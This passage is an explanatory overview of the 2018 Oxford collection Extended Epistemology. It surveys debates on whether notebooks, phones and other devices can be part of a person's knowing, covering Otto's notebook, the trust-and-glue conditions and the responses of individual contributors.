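# Extended Epistemology (2018): the Oxford collection on whether devices can be part of what we know

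## What is the book about, and what does a reader need to know first?

*Extended Epistemology* is a collection of philosophical essays about whether things outside a person's body, such as notebooks and phones, can be part of that person's knowing. Epistemology is the branch of philosophy that asks what knowledge is and how it differs from a lucky guess. J. Adam Carter, Andy Clark, Jesper Kallestrup, S. Orestis Palermos and Duncan Pritchard edited the book, which Oxford University Press published in 2018. They start from extended cognition, the thesis that cognitive processes such as remembering can have parts outside the body, and ask what follows for epistemology. The book has an introduction and sixteen chapters. Seven chapters deal with foundational issues, and several of those attack the idea. The other nine, under the heading of applications and new directions, apply it to education,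 digital technology, ethics and Confucian philosophy.

The same five people made up the team of the Extended Knowledge project at the University of Edinburgh, which Pritchard led. It ran from January 2013 to February 2016, and the university records £505,482 of funding from the UK's Arts and Humanities Research Council. The team planned three phases of work: mapping the ways knowledge might reach beyond the person, working out the consequences of extended cognition for the theory of knowledge, and asking whether knowledge can be spread across a group. The second phase roughly matches this book, and the third matches a companion volume, *Socially Extended Epistemology*, which Carter, Clark and colleagues published in August 2018. The companion is about distributed cognition, which several people carry out together, with or without tools, and whose success may belong to the group.

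### Otto, Inga and the 1998 argument

Nearly everything in the book goes back to a thirteen-page article by two philosophers. Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, asked where the mind stops and the rest of the world begins. (A footnote explains that the authors appear in order of how strongly they believe the central thesis. Clark comes first.)

Clark and Chalmers began with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into slots. A player can rotate a shape in imagination or press a button that rotates it on the screen. They cited measurements by the cognitive scientists David Kirsh and Paul Maglio showing that turning a shape by 90 degrees takes about 1,000 milliseconds in the head and about 300 with the button, including the time to select the button. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit, so pressing it looks like part of their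 reasoning. Clark and Chalmers then imagined a future player with a brain implant that rotates shapes as fast as the computer does. The implant's work seems clearly to be part of that player's thinking. But the only obvious difference between the implant and the button is that the implant is inside the skull, and the dispute is about whether that matters.

Clark and Chalmers drew what philosophers now call the parity principle from cases like these. Under this principle, if a part of the world does a job during someone's task, and we would unhesitatingly count that job as cognitive if it went on in the head, then that part of the world is part of the cognitive process. The principle tests for prejudice about location by having us describe the job and decide whether it is cognitive before we consider where it happens.

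Clark and Chalmers invented two characters to answer a sceptic who accepts all this but still holds that beliefs stay in the head. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease, so he carries a notebook everywhere, writes down what he learns and looks it up when he needs it. He hears about the same exhibition, finds the address in his notebook, and goes to 53rd Street.

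Everyone agrees that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled the address, since most of a person's beliefs are stored in memory and not in use at any given moment. Clark and Chalmers held that Otto also believed it before he opened his notebook, because the entry does for him what the stored memory does for Inga. The entry is available when he needs it and, together with his wish to see the exhibition, explains why he walks to 53rd Street.

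Clark and Chalmers rejected the natural reply that Otto believes only that the address is in his notebook, and acquires the belief about the museum when he reads the entry. They thought this added a useless step. Nobody explains Inga's walk by her belief that the address is in her memory, and Otto uses his notebook as constantly and unthinkingly as she uses her memory. They also imagined a Twin Otto, identical to Otto from the skin inwards, who walks to 51st Street because he once wrote down that address by mistake. If the best explanation is that the two men believe different things, the difference between their beliefs lies in the notebooks.

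How persuasive this is depends on whether the reader accepts functionalism, the view that what makes something a belief is the role it plays, not what it is made of or where it is. A reader who thinks a belief must also consist of the right sort of inner representation will not be persuaded by the Otto example, however well the notebook works. Clark and Chalmers argued that people ought to use the word "belief" in a way that includes Otto's case, because the wider concept explains more. They acknowledged that they were not reporting how people ordinarily use the word.

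### The trust-and-glue conditions

If a notebook can be part of a mind, what about a phone directory, or the whole internet? Clark and Chalmers offered no sharp boundary. They picked out four features of Otto's case that make it a clear one:

1. The notebook is a constant in his life, and he rarely acts without consulting it where it would be relevant.
2. He can get at the information in it without difficulty.
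3. He automatically accepts what he finds there.
4. He consciously accepted the information at some time in the past, and it is in the notebook because he did.

They called the fourth arguable because people may pick up beliefs through subliminal perception without ever consciously accepting them, and those still seem to be beliefs. When Clark restated the test in his book *Supersizing the Mind* (2008), he kept three conditions, which became known as the trust-and-glue conditions. As Carter and Kallestrup (2018) quote them in *Extended circularity*, the resource must be reliably available and typically used; the person must more or less automatically accept what it supplies, trusting it about as much as clear biological memory; and the information must be easy to access when needed.

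The missing fourth condition matters for devices such as phones. Otto vetted every line of his notebook as he wrote it, but a phone is full of material that other people put there and its owner has never seen. The case for counting most of that material among the owner's beliefs is weak under the four features of 1998 and stronger under the three conditions of 2008, provided the owner trusts the phone and keeps it close. In 1998 Clark and Chalmers expected the internet to fail several of their criteria unless the user was unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting.

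### Extended cognition, the extended mind and embedded cognition

The Tetris argument supports extended cognition, the thesis that a process such as remembering or working something out can have parts outside the body. The Otto argument supports the extended mind thesis, that a state such as a belief can have such parts too. The second thesis is stronger, and Carter and Kallestrup point out that the first does not entail it. Someone could say that Otto remembers by a process that includes looking in his notebook, yet deny that he believed anything about 53rd Street while the notebook was shut. Clark moves freely between the two theses. Carter and Kallestrup trace this to his view that beliefs are processes, whereas most philosophers take them to be states.

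The rival to both is embedded cognition. On this view, thinking may rely heavily on outside tools, and some thinking may be impossible without them, but all of it takes place inside the person, so the tools are causes of thought rather than parts of it. Wheeler, in *Knowledge, Credit, and the Extended Mind, or what Calvisius Sabinus got Right*, compares their role to that of gravity when a footballer bends a free kick round the wall, since the kick needs gravity but gravity isn't part of the player's skill.

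Observation alone will not easily settle the dispute, since both sides can agree on every fact about how often Otto opens his notebook and how lost he would be without it. The dispute still matters to the theory of knowledge, as Wheeler shows with a memory experiment that Betsy Sparrow and colleagues published in 2011. Participants typed forty trivia statements into a computer. Half the participants were told that the computer would save what they typed, and half that it would delete it. Those who expected deletion later recalled more. Being explicitly told to remember the statements made no significant difference. A follow-up study suggested that people who had not memorised an item tended to remember where on the computer to find it.

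Take someone in that position, who remembers where a fact is saved but not the fact, and who has not yet looked it up. Does this person know the fact, or only how to find it? Wheeler's answer is that it depends on which view of the mind is right. If the computer is part of the person's cognitive machinery, the fact is already stored in that machinery, and the person knows it. If the computer is only a useful tool, the person knows how to find the fact and no more. (Wheeler uses "mind" and "cognition" interchangeably. Since the case turns on a stored belief, it is the extended mind that is at stake in it.)

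### When a reliable true belief is not knowledge

The other half of the background comes from epistemology. Reliabilism is a family of theories that became prominent in the late twentieth century. A simple form of it holds that knowledge is true belief produced by a reliable process. In 1990 the philosopher Keith Lehrer devised a much-discussed counterexample. A man called TrueTemp has, without knowing it, a device in his head that regularly gives him accurate beliefs about the temperature around him. His beliefs are true and reliably produced, but most philosophers who consider the case judge that he does not know the temperature. Carter and Kallestrup describe him as little more than a parrot for the device.

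Many epistemologists respond by adding an ability condition, also called the credit condition. It holds that a person knows something only if the truth of their belief is significantly creditable to their cognitive ability. TrueTemp fails this condition because his accuracy comes from the implant rather than his own ability. Carter and Kallestrup give a second case that isolates the condition better. You read the temperature off a broken thermometer whose reading varies at random between 15 and 25 degrees. Somebody next door, without meaning to, keeps changing the temperature of the room so that it always matches what you believe. Your belief is true, and it would have been true whatever the thermometer read. You still do not know the temperature, because the room is being adjusted to match your belief, when your belief should depend on the room's temperature.

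The wider theory behind the condition is virtue reliabilism, the view that knowledge comes from reliable cognitive abilities, such as good eyesight or memory. "Virtue" here means an excellence, not necessarily good character. *Varieties of Externalism*, by Carter, Kallestrup and colleagues, retells the philosopher Ernest Sosa's archery example. A skilled archer shoots, a gust blows the arrow off course, and a guardian angel steers it back to the target. The shot was skilful and it hit, but it did not hit *because* it was skilful. On this theory, knowledge requires that link between skill and success.

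Unlike virtue reliabilists, access internalists hold that whatever justifies a belief must be available to the believer on reflection. They cite imaginary clairvoyants whose faculty is reliable but who have no reason to think so, and whose beliefs therefore seem unjustified. They also cite the victim of an all-deceiving demon, whose beliefs are mostly false but who has exactly the same experiences as a normal person and so, they say, exactly as much justification. Otto worries access internalists because, when his notebook is shut, he cannot call up its contents by reflection.

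### Where the two subjects meet

The word "internalism" names a different view in each field. Access internalism concerns what a person can find by reflection. What Wheeler calls cognitive internalism concerns where the machinery of thought is located. Reliabilists reject access internalism but have generally assumed cognitive internalism. Alvin Goldman, a founder of reliabilism, wrote in 1979 that cognitive operations are most plausibly the operations of equipment inside the organism.

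Once someone questions that assumption, a short argument leads to extended knowledge, which is knowledge that an extended cognitive process produces or stores. Knowledge requires a true belief that can be credited to the person's cognitive abilities. Those abilities depend on cognitive processes, and if extended cognition is true, some of those processes include devices. A true belief could therefore be credited to an ability that includes a device, and the device would then be part of the knowing as well as one of its causes.

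The argument concludes only that a device could be part of what someone knows. It doesn't imply that everyone with a reliable gadget knows what it displays, and TrueTemp's case is a reason to doubt that stronger claim. His device is inside his skull but still isn't part of his abilities, so being in the head is evidently not enough. He lacks cognitive integration, which means that a resource fits into a person's other abilities so that its successes count as that person's own. If integration is what matters, being outside the head may not rule a device out, and the question becomes what integration requires.

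Carter and Kallestrup argue that defenders of extended cognition cannot stay neutral about knowledge. Biological memory normally lets people know things, so if Otto's notebook is part of his memory, it should do the same for him. If it cannot, that is a reason to doubt that the notebook is part of his memory.

### Who stands where

The contributors disagree about this argument. Pritchard defends extended knowledge on the basis of integration, and his standard is low enough that a child wearing night-vision glasses meets it. Wheeler and Richard Menary are also sympathetic, while Chienkuo Mi and Shane Ryan accept extended knowledge only if the person reflects. Carter and Kallestrup support the idea, but they raise one of the harder puzzles in the book, which is how Otto could ever establish that his notebook is reliable.

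Declan Smithies rejects the extended mind because it conflicts with access internalism. Kenneth Aizawa denies that meeting the trust-and-glue conditions makes a resource part of anyone's cognition, and Boaz Miller and Isaac Record object to the demand for automatic trust. Fred Adams, who argued alongside Aizawa against extended cognition for years, ends by allowing one possible case of extended knowledge, which arises when people intend something together. The review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* (2018) called this conclusion surprising, given his earlier position.

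A third group asks what the idea would change in other fields. Ben Kotzee considers what credit students deserve when they rely on technology, Paul Smart examines the internet and emerging digital devices, and Mark Alfano and Joshua August Skorburg look at the news media. Heather Battaly tests the idea against virtue responsibilism, which treats intellectual virtues as acquired character traits, such as open-mindedness. Eric Hutton finds something like extended knowledge in the Confucian thinker Xunzi, who thought that knowledge of the Way spans many generations of sages. Carter, Clark and Palermos close the book with a chapter on law and ethics, including whether searching a phone is more like searching a mind than a bag.

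In her chapter, Zoe Drayson compares Clark and Chalmers's argument with Timothy Williamson's argument that knowledge is itself a mental state. She finds that both rest on the claim that a mental state extending beyond the head gives a more general explanation of what people do. Anyone convinced by that reasoning in one case should, other things being equal, accept it in the other.

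## When does what a device supplies count as its user's knowledge?

Many of the contributors accept that knowledge has to be creditable to the knower's own abilities, but they disagree about when a device counts as part of those abilities. In Pritchard's chapter, as the review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* (NDPR) describes it, a child wearing night-vision glasses can know what is in front of her in the dark. The glasses only have to be integrated with the abilities she already has. She doesn't have to reflect on how they work or have an intellectual virtue such as open-mindedness.

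In *Extended virtue epistemology* (2018), an article separate from his chapter, Pritchard explains that an integrated process passes its results to the person's other processes and responds to theirs. For example, something I see stirs a memory, and the memory changes where I look next. If my eyes and my memory conflict, I discount one of them or wait for more evidence. None of this requires me to have reasons for trusting my eyes, so Pritchard sees no need for the child to have reasons for trusting the glasses.

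Pritchard asks for much more from education. He accepts that a child can know a huge stock of facts because her device gives her instant, reliable access to them, even if she only repeats them and never questions them or uses them in an inquiry of her own. But he thinks a school system that produced her would be seriously deficient, because she has none of the intellectual virtues, and he argues that a device cannot be part of those. His example is a gadget that challenges its owner whenever she jumps to a conclusion. She might come to use it so smoothly that it becomes part of her thinking, but that is only a habit. To have the virtue of conscientiousness, she must endorse the habit because she cares about the truth, and form a view about why the gadget helps. Pritchard says she is then using the gadget as an instrument, and the credit goes to her unextended character. It follows, rather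 oddly, that the more thoughtfully someone relies on a device, the weaker the case for calling it part of her mind.

### The student with the note cards

Aizawa tests the trust-and-glue conditions with a story about an exam. Opie goes to class, does the reading and studies hard. Otis instead copies material from the textbook onto cards, smuggles them into the exam and reads the answers off them. Both score 92. When the professor confronts Otis, he replies that the cards were part of his mind because they were always available and easy to use, and he trusted them automatically. He adds that using them was no different from using a calculator, which the exam rules allowed. She fails him anyway, saying that his performance didn't draw on the capacities she was testing.

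Aizawa concludes that a resource can meet the trust-and-glue conditions without being part of anyone's cognition. He recommends a stricter test that requires cognition to involve operations on representations with non-derived content. The meaning of such representations, unlike that of ink on a card, does not depend on human convention.

Wheeler replies that Otis doesn't meet the conditions, because he made the cards for one exam and never incorporated them into his life. Wheeler would accept that Otis knew the chemistry before he walked into the room if he had relied on the cards long enough for them to become an ordinary part of how he thinks. Aizawa would still deny it, so the story mostly brings out a disagreement that was already there. The fail mark is little evidence either way, since an examiner can punish a student for sneaking in notes without having any theory of what the student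 knows. The NDPR review adds that the norms of education are unusual and that credit may work differently there than elsewhere.

Kotzee argues that the student's credit comes from learning to use the technology correctly, not from how thoroughly the technology is integrated into the student's character. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews takes this to suggest that extended knowledge is knowledge of how to do something, which fits badly with the claim that Otto knows where the museum is.

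### Remembering the fact or remembering the folder

Wheeler compares Otis to the participants in *Google Effects on Memory* (Sparrow, Liu and Wegner, 2011), who typed trivia into a computer they used only for the study. Later researchers have reproduced the paper's main finding, that people remember less of what they expect a computer to save.

Schooler and Storm (2021), in *Saved information is remembered less well than deleted information*, ran two experiments in response to doubts about whether the effect was robust. They found it when participants thought saving was reliable. *Internet use, users, and cognition* also found the effect, and again telling people to remember made no significant difference.

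The rest of the 2011 paper has weaker support. Sparrow and colleagues reported that people who expect to have access to information are better at remembering where it is, but *Internet use, users, and cognition* found no significant difference between overall recall of the statements and of the folders. According to Harvard Magazine's *Daniel Wegner finds that access to information online changes memory function*, the first of the original experiments showed that hard trivia questions make people more likely to think of words like "Google". A replication study states its result in its title, *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a "Google Stroop effect"*. A Stroop task measures how much a word distracts someone who is trying to name the colour it is printed in. The British Psychological Society also pointed out that the 2011 study didn't involve the internet,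 and that writing the statements in a notebook might have had the same effect.

Wheeler can accept all of this, because his argument needs only someone who remembers where a fact is saved but not the fact itself. He remarks that such people may be too familiar to need experimental proof. One objection is that such a person can't know a fact she isn't conscious of until it appears on the screen. Wheeler answers that people aren't conscious of most of what they know either.

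### Who gets the credit for the gun in the suitcase?

The philosopher Krist Vaesen argued in 2011 that if extended cognition is true, the credit condition on knowledge is false. His example is Sissi, who inspects baggage at an airport. Inspectors get bored and stop paying attention, so the airport installs scanners that occasionally show a false image of something suspicious. Inspectors click on the image to find out whether it is fake, which keeps them alert. One day a suitcase contains a real gun, and Sissi spots it. With the old scanner she would probably have missed it, although the abilities in her brain have not changed. Vaesen concludes that Sissi knows there is a gun, but that the credit belongs to the technology or to whoever decided to install it.

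Wheeler answers that Vaesen conflates extended cognition with embedded cognition. Vaesen uses what he calls an "ultralight version" of the idea, which requires only that human thinking depend heavily on outside resources, and a defender of embedded cognition would accept that too. If the scanner is literally part of Sissi's cognitive system, then the ability that found the gun is hers and she earns the credit, as Vaesen allows. If the scanner is only a tool, Sissi may be a counterexample to the credit condition, but her case has no bearing on extended cognition.

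Sissi's case may still be a counterexample to the credit condition. Wheeler suspects that philosophers may have to relax the condition, but he tries to limit the damage by arguing that her case is unusual. Someone who looks up a fact on a phone could often have used the same abilities to find it in a book, and people's brains usually adapt to the tools they use. Sissi, however, would probably have missed the gun without the new scanner, and her brain didn't change when it arrived. A simpler answer is to give Sissi the credit. Strong coffee might have kept her just as alert, and she would still have been credited with finding the gun.

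Wheeler still has to explain what makes an extended ability the user's own, and he turns to Calvisius Sabinus, a very rich Roman whom Seneca mocked in one of his letters. Sabinus had such a bad memory that he forgot the names of Ulysses and Achilles. He bought slaves, had each one memorise poetry, and stationed them at the end of his couch during dinner parties to feed him lines. He believed he knew whatever any of his slaves knew.

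Wheeler thinks Sabinus was right that a person who owns a cognitive resource and uses it correctly earns credit for what it supplies, but wrong about what kind of ownership counts. A person owns a resource in the relevant sense when it is functionally integrated, meaning that it works together with the rest of their cognitive system in the right way; legal ownership isn't enough. Integration matters for knowledge because knowledge requires this credit.

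The NDPR review calls the suggestion compelling but questions what ownership adds if Wheeler defines it as integration, which philosophers were already using to mark the boundary of the mind. Wheeler's view offers a partial answer, that a resource can be cognitive without belonging to anyone in particular, and ownership determines whose it is. The bigger gap is that he never says what the right kind of integration is. He turns down a formal measure by the philosopher Robert Rupert, who takes it to show that cognition doesn't in fact extend, and he mentions the trust-and-glue conditions as one possible alternative.

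### A phone book, a thermometer and Otto's notebook

Carter and Kallestrup argue that the trust-and-glue conditions can't do that job. They begin with Telo, who has a normal memory and keeps a phone book in his desk drawer so that he doesn't have to memorise numbers. His case is a standard example of cognitive bloat, the objection that extended cognition counts far too much of the world as part of the mind. If the phone book is part of Telo's memory, he seems to know every number in it, which sounds absurd. *Digitally extended knowledge* explains that bloat is an extra problem for knowledge because people generally think of knowledge as an achievement. Telo's drawer might be too far away to count as easy access, but a critic can change the example so that the phone book is closer.

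TrueTemp, the man with a hidden thermometer in his head, meets all three conditions as well. The device is always there, he gets its information without effort, and he believes it automatically. Carter and Kallestrup suggest that he lacks knowledge because he has never taken a view of the thermometer's reliability. He doesn't know it exists. They therefore also require the user to *endorse* the resource as reliable. They take the idea from a 2010 article by Pritchard, who doubted that Otto would have knowledge if he had no idea where his information came from or whether it was reliable.

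One objection to requiring endorsement is that Inga never endorsed her own memory, and small children don't endorse theirs. Carter and Kallestrup reply that Clark designed his conditions for non-biological resources, so brains can be exempt. They also suggest waiving the requirement when a device merely replaces something that members of the species are normally born with.

They then tighten the requirement. Suppose TrueTemp learns of his thermometer and decides that it is reliable because he read so in a fortune cookie. He is no better off than before, so the endorsement must itself come from a *reliable* source. Otto's biological memory is failing, so he can't reliably endorse his notebook from memory. The notebook is reliable, but using it to endorse itself would be like trusting a guidebook to Rome because a sentence in it states that everything in the guidebook is correct. The endorsement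 therefore has to be *non-circular* too, and Otto seems to have nothing left to base it on.

Otto can't build up a track record for his notebook in the natural way, which is to write down truths, look them up later and see that the entries are still correct. He would have to compare each entry with what he originally wrote, which he can't remember. People with good memories also have to meet the requirement, but they can make the comparison, so the puzzle is hardest for the people who most need their devices.

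Another way out is for a trusted friend with an excellent memory to check Otto's notebook and tell him that it is reliable. Carter and Kallestrup agree that this endorsement is reliable and non-circular, but they see two difficulties. First, Otto will soon forget what his friend said unless he writes it down, and if he writes it in the notebook, the endorsement becomes circular again. (They mention that he could write it somewhere else, but don't pursue this.) Second, if someone reliable told TrueTemp that he could sense the exact temperature, he ought to be suspicious, because he has no other reason to think that he or anyone else has such a power. So the endorsement must also be *rational* from the person's own point of view. They doubt that Otto can manage this, since he would have to understand what makes his method reliable and revise his other beliefs to fit, and both tasks draw heavily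 on memory.

The last step is less convincing than the others. TrueTemp has good reason to be suspicious because a thermometer in the head is bizarre, whereas everyone knows what notebooks do. Carter and Kallestrup concede in a footnote that Otto may know that his writing stays where he put it. As Wheeler describes him, Otto has a mild form of the disease and can't retain certain kinds of facts, so he could forget a street name and still remember that writing stays on the page.

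The remaining reply is that the circularity is harmless. The philosopher Michael Bergmann holds that circular reasoning of this kind is bad only when somebody doubts the conclusion. Otherwise, it can spell out what a person is already committed to. Carter and Kallestrup answer that even an Otto with no opinion about his notebook couldn't use the track-record argument to learn that it is reliable. To get from "I wrote this down, and here it is" to "the notebook preserved it", he must already accept that the notebook preserves things. This seems right about an Otto with no opinion, but it is less clear that the point answers Bergmann, who had in mind people making explicit what they already accept. The Otto of the original story is such a person, because he trusts his notebook completely.

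Carter and Kallestrup acknowledge that they have shown neither that extended cognition is false nor that epistemology has no room for it. They call their result a puzzle that defenders of extended cognition must face. The NDPR review replies that circularity is a problem for most theories of knowledge, so extended knowledge may be no worse off. This reply has some force, because Inga can't check her memory without relying on memory. But Carter and Kallestrup point out that some philosophers excuse circularity in the most basic forms of reasoning because nobody can test those independently. That excuse doesn't apply to Otto's notebook, because someone with Inga's memory could test it.

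Carter and Kallestrup's own account raises further problems. If endorsement is unnecessary when a device replaces a normal human endowment, then Otto's notebook, which replaces his memory, shouldn't need endorsing, and the puzzle doesn't arise. The new requirement also fails to exclude Telo. He has a good memory and years of correctly dialled numbers, so he can endorse his phone book reliably, rationally and without circular reasoning. They wanted a test that would admit Otto and exclude Telo, but theirs comes close to doing the reverse. It also conflicts with Pritchard's later view that a user who consciously forms reasons for relying on a device has turned it into an instrument.

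### Does Otto have a belief at all?

Smithies, in *Access Internalism and the Extended Mind*, argues that the question of Otto's knowledge doesn't arise, because the sentence in the notebook isn't one of his beliefs. He starts from access internalism, which he defends using sentences that nobody could be justified in believing, such as "It's raining, but I have no justification for believing that it's raining." Suppose someone could have justification for believing that it's raining but lack justification for thinking that they had it. They would then have justification for denying that they had it, or at least for treating the matter as open, so they would be justified in believing the absurd sentence or one very like it. Smithies concludes that whenever people have justification for a belief, they also have justification for thinking that they do. He thinks the best explanation is that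 people can find whatever justifies their beliefs by introspection, and can then work out by reasoning alone what it supports.

The argument against Otto starts from the premise that anything that can justify a belief is open to introspection. Any belief can help to justify other beliefs, at least when it is justified itself. But Otto finds out what is in his notebook by looking at it, which is perception rather than introspection. So the contents of the notebook are not among his beliefs.

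Clark and Chalmers answered the claim about perception by saying that, from the standpoint of the whole system of Otto plus notebook, reading an entry is more like information moving around inside a brain. Smithies responds with a case in which Otto misreads "53rd Street" as "51st Street". If the entry is a belief, Otto believes that the museum is on 53rd Street while also believing that he doesn't believe this. That combination is irrational, yet Otto has only misread a word, which isn't irrational. By contrast, Smithies holds that Inga is briefly irrational when she fails to retrieve a stored address. Many readers will find this hard to accept, because a lapse of memory looks like bad luck, much as a misreading does. If it is, there is less difference between Otto and Inga.

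Smithies's argument depends on access internalism, the premise that whatever justifies a belief must be open to introspection. Reliabilists such as Pritchard reject this premise, and unless they are first persuaded of it, the argument gives them no reason to deny that Otto's notebook can give him knowledge. Carter and Kallestrup suggest that internalism and extended cognition conflict only if one assumes that knowledge depends solely on facts about the biological person. This doesn't seem to answer Smithies's objection, which is about how Otto accesses the information, not where it is. Smithies allows that in a science-fiction case a belief could be located outside the skull, provided its owner could access it by introspection.

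## How careful must people be with the technology they rely on?

Otto trusts his notebook automatically, as the trust-and-glue conditions require. Chalmers wrote in 2011 that his iPhone seemed to meet the tests for being part of his mind, and Clark listed iPhones, BlackBerrys and laptops as candidates. In *Taking iPhone Seriously*, Record and Miller argue that responsible people don't trust most of their devices automatically. Their example is a driver who navigates with a phone's GPS.

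### Driving with a phone

Record and Miller draw on a 2012 study by Barry Brown and Eric Laurier, who described everyday problems with driving by GPS. The driver may have typed in the wrong destination. The map may be wrong, an instruction may come too late to change lanes safely, and it may be unclear whether "continue" involves a turn. Skilled drivers cope by checking the route before they set off, comparing instructions with the road signs, and ignoring the spoken instructions when they leave the route to buy fuel.

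A driver who glances at the screen to see that it is still on is only monitoring the phone, and Record and Miller accept that a person can monitor a device and still trust it automatically. But a driver who compares an instruction with a street sign is actively checking it, and withholds trust until the sign confirms it. The drivers who end up on railway tracks or in the sea are the ones who trust automatically. Under the trust condition, the phone is therefore part of a careless driver's mind but not of a careful driver's, which Record and Miller think is the wrong way round.

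Clark had already conceded something close to this in an exchange with the philosopher Kim Sterelny. Sterelny pointed out that other people can tamper with notebooks and similar tools, so users have to guard against deception in a way they needn't with their own memories. Clark replied that if Otto grew suspicious and started double-checking his notebook, it would no longer clearly count as part of his mind. A memory that Inga doubts is still her memory, so Clark was treating the notebook and the memory differently. He thought this did no harm because such doubts are rare, but Record and Miller use the GPS to argue that they are common.

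Clark conceded more than he needed to. As Record and Miller point out, he could have said that people doubt hazy memories too, and that a notebook, like a memory, can still be part of the mind when its owner doubts it. This seems the better reply, and it fits the parity principle. But it means giving up automatic trust as a condition, and Record and Miller think the extended mind thesis would be severely weakened without that condition.

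Their second argument is that the duty to check grows with the stakes. A surgeon about to use a technique needs more evidence that it is safe than someone watching it in a television drama. If that is right, a reliable phone could be part of a person's mind when little is at risk but not when a mistake would be dangerous. The argument assumes that the stakes affect whether a belief is justified. A philosopher who rejects this can say that the surgeon and the viewer need the same evidence to be justified, but the surgeon has more reason to double-check before acting.

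The third argument concerns the condition that Clark later dropped, that the person once consciously accepted the information. Record and Miller argue that keeping this condition excludes most of what phones supply, including the maps, while dropping it brings back cognitive bloat, as with Telo and his phone book. One compromise is to let other people endorse the information, but nobody endorses what an algorithm generates. Users would also still have to check some results themselves, which again conflicts with automatic trust.

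An obvious objection is that today's phones happen to fall short, which doesn't show that minds can't extend. Record and Miller reply that defenders of the extended mind present phones as examples, so either the thesis is wrong or its defenders are misapplying it. They add that the thesis would be trivial if it held only for imaginary devices like the Babel fish, the creature in Douglas Adams's novels that lives in the ear and translates alien languages. This second reply leaves out real devices that aren't much like a GPS, such as Otto's notebook. Otto wrote every entry himself, so the third argument doesn't apply to it.

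### Checking without noticing

In *What ‘Extended Me’ Knows* (2015), Clark presented the conflict between trust and care as a dilemma. If Otto consciously examines his notebook, he is treating it as equipment, and it looks less like part of him. If he never examines it, it seems unable to give him knowledge by the standards of virtue epistemologists such as Pritchard. So the better a tool works as part of the mind, the less its user can scrutinise it. Clark noticed that in Pritchard's 2010 retelling, Otto knows his memory is failing and adopts the notebook to compensate. Clark and Chalmers had deliberately left that out, because people don't normally think about their biological memory when they use it.

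Clark argues that people can check their technology unconsciously. He relies on predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts sensory input and corrects itself when it is wrong. On this theory, the brain also estimates how reliable each source of information is in the circumstances, so it gives vision less weight in fog. Clark proposes that the brain can assess a notebook's reliability in the same way.

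He illustrates this with the broken thermometer, but now the hidden helper who keeps the room at whatever temperature it shows takes every Wednesday off. A person he calls Temp2 comes to associate Wednesdays with bad readings and ignores the thermometer on those days without noticing. If the helper started taking Tuesdays off instead, she would slowly adapt. This example has a problem that Otto's notebook doesn't, because on the other six days the helper still adjusts the room to fit the reading, which was the reason for denying that anyone in this position knows the temperature.

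Unconscious checking may miss some errors. Temp2 can learn because the errors follow a pattern, but a GPS that is right for years and then sends its user onto a railway line gives her brain no pattern to learn from. Clark also describes the hollow-face illusion, in which the inside of a mask looks like an ordinary face because the brain expects noses to stick out. He uses it to show how strongly expectations shape perception, but it also shows that the brain's automatic weighing of evidence can go wrong.

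Record and Miller object that unconscious processes don't let people explain or justify the results. A driver sometimes has to work out what is wrong with a route, and an uneasy feeling about it isn't enough. They support this with the distinction between fast, automatic thinking and slow, deliberate thinking, which they acknowledge is disputed. They also consider whether checking the road signs could itself become automatic, so that a skilled driver automatically trusts the phone and the signs together. They answer that some tasks require people to slow down and think, as pilots do when they read a checklist aloud before take-off. But they don't object if Clark and Chalmers want to reinterpret automatic trust in this way. This is a large concession, since a phone could then count as part of a skilled driver's mind on most ordinary journeys.

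Clark sees a use for conscious checking. If a calculator gives an answer far from my rough estimate, I can ask whether the machine is faulty or I pressed the wrong key. He also expects most new tools to need a period of deliberate care, though not replacement lenses after cataract surgery, which patients can trust almost at once. But he thinks this care, while it lasts, counts against the tool being part of the mind.

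### Does careful use take good character?

Other contributors ask for more than Clark does. Battaly asks whether extended processes could be virtues in the responsibilist sense, which requires good motives as well as reliable results. According to the NDPR review of her chapter, she sees no reason why some couldn't be, but she finds several conflicts between extended processes and responsibilism. Virtues are stable, but some pairings of person and device don't last. Responsibilists also often hold internalist views of justification, which don't seem to fit extended cognition.

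The point about stability doesn't count against Otto, because his notebook is a constant in his life. Motivation seems harder to accommodate because a notebook has no motives, although its owner's concern for the truth might be enough. Battaly looks for ways to combine the two theories in cases where a mind extends to other people, who have motives of their own.

Mi and Ryan (2018), in *Reflective knowledge*, hold that extended knowledge requires reflective knowledge. In their abstract, they present this requirement as the way to handle updated versions of TrueTemp and of a case about a careless maths student, which threaten less demanding accounts. Their idea of reflection draws on Confucianism and on the same distinction between fast and slow thinking that Record and Miller use against Clark.

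Menary, in *Keeping track with things*, explains in evolutionary terms how humans came to invent tools, such as maps and compasses, for tracking features of their surroundings. The NDPR review calls his position a "responsible reliabilism", on which the tools are reliable but the user must apply them diligently to succeed. This view fits GPS well, since a driver can misuse an accurate map.

### The web and the news

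According to the same review, Smart's chapter assesses the internet by its accessibility, availability, trust, personalisation and reciprocity (whether user and technology influence each other). The reviewer concludes from it that the web may not extend anyone's mind yet, but that the idea will seem less implausible as technology advances.

In a related article, *Extended Cognition and the Internet*, Smart (2017) shows why even availability is complicated. A smartphone is about as portable as Otto's notebook, but the notebook contains the museum's address, whereas a phone often has to fetch it and may be useless without a signal. Smart concludes that the information has to be available, not just the device. This seems to imply that someone could lose her web-based beliefs whenever her train enters a tunnel. Clark and Chalmers answer that occasional interruptions don't matter, because the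 brain also loses some of its capacities during sleep.

Personalisation makes a service fit its user better but can also make it harder to check. Record and Miller point out that personalised maps show different businesses to different people, and users can't see how the software decides what to leave out.

Alfano and Skorburg, in *Extended Knowledge, the Recognition Heuristic, and Epistemic Injustice*, find a similar problem in the news media. They start from a mental shortcut in which people who recognise only one of two things assume it is the bigger or more important one. In a well-known experiment, Germans did better than Americans at judging which of two American cities had more people. The Germans had heard of fewer of the cities, and those they had heard of tended to be large. The shortcut works when the better-known things tend to be bigger, but people don't seem to notice when this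 isn't the case. In two studies about German cities, participants used the shortcut 90% of the time when it suited the question and 92% of the time when it didn't.

Alfano and Skorburg tested how closely press coverage follows population by counting the *New York Times* articles that mentioned cities in Germany, Turkey, Argentina, Thailand and Nigeria. Within each country, the correlation between a city's population and its coverage ranged from 0.41 to 0.98, but it fell to 0.19 for all the cities combined. A few big cities also inflated the national figures. Berlin alone received 135,000 of the 172,488 mentions of German cities.

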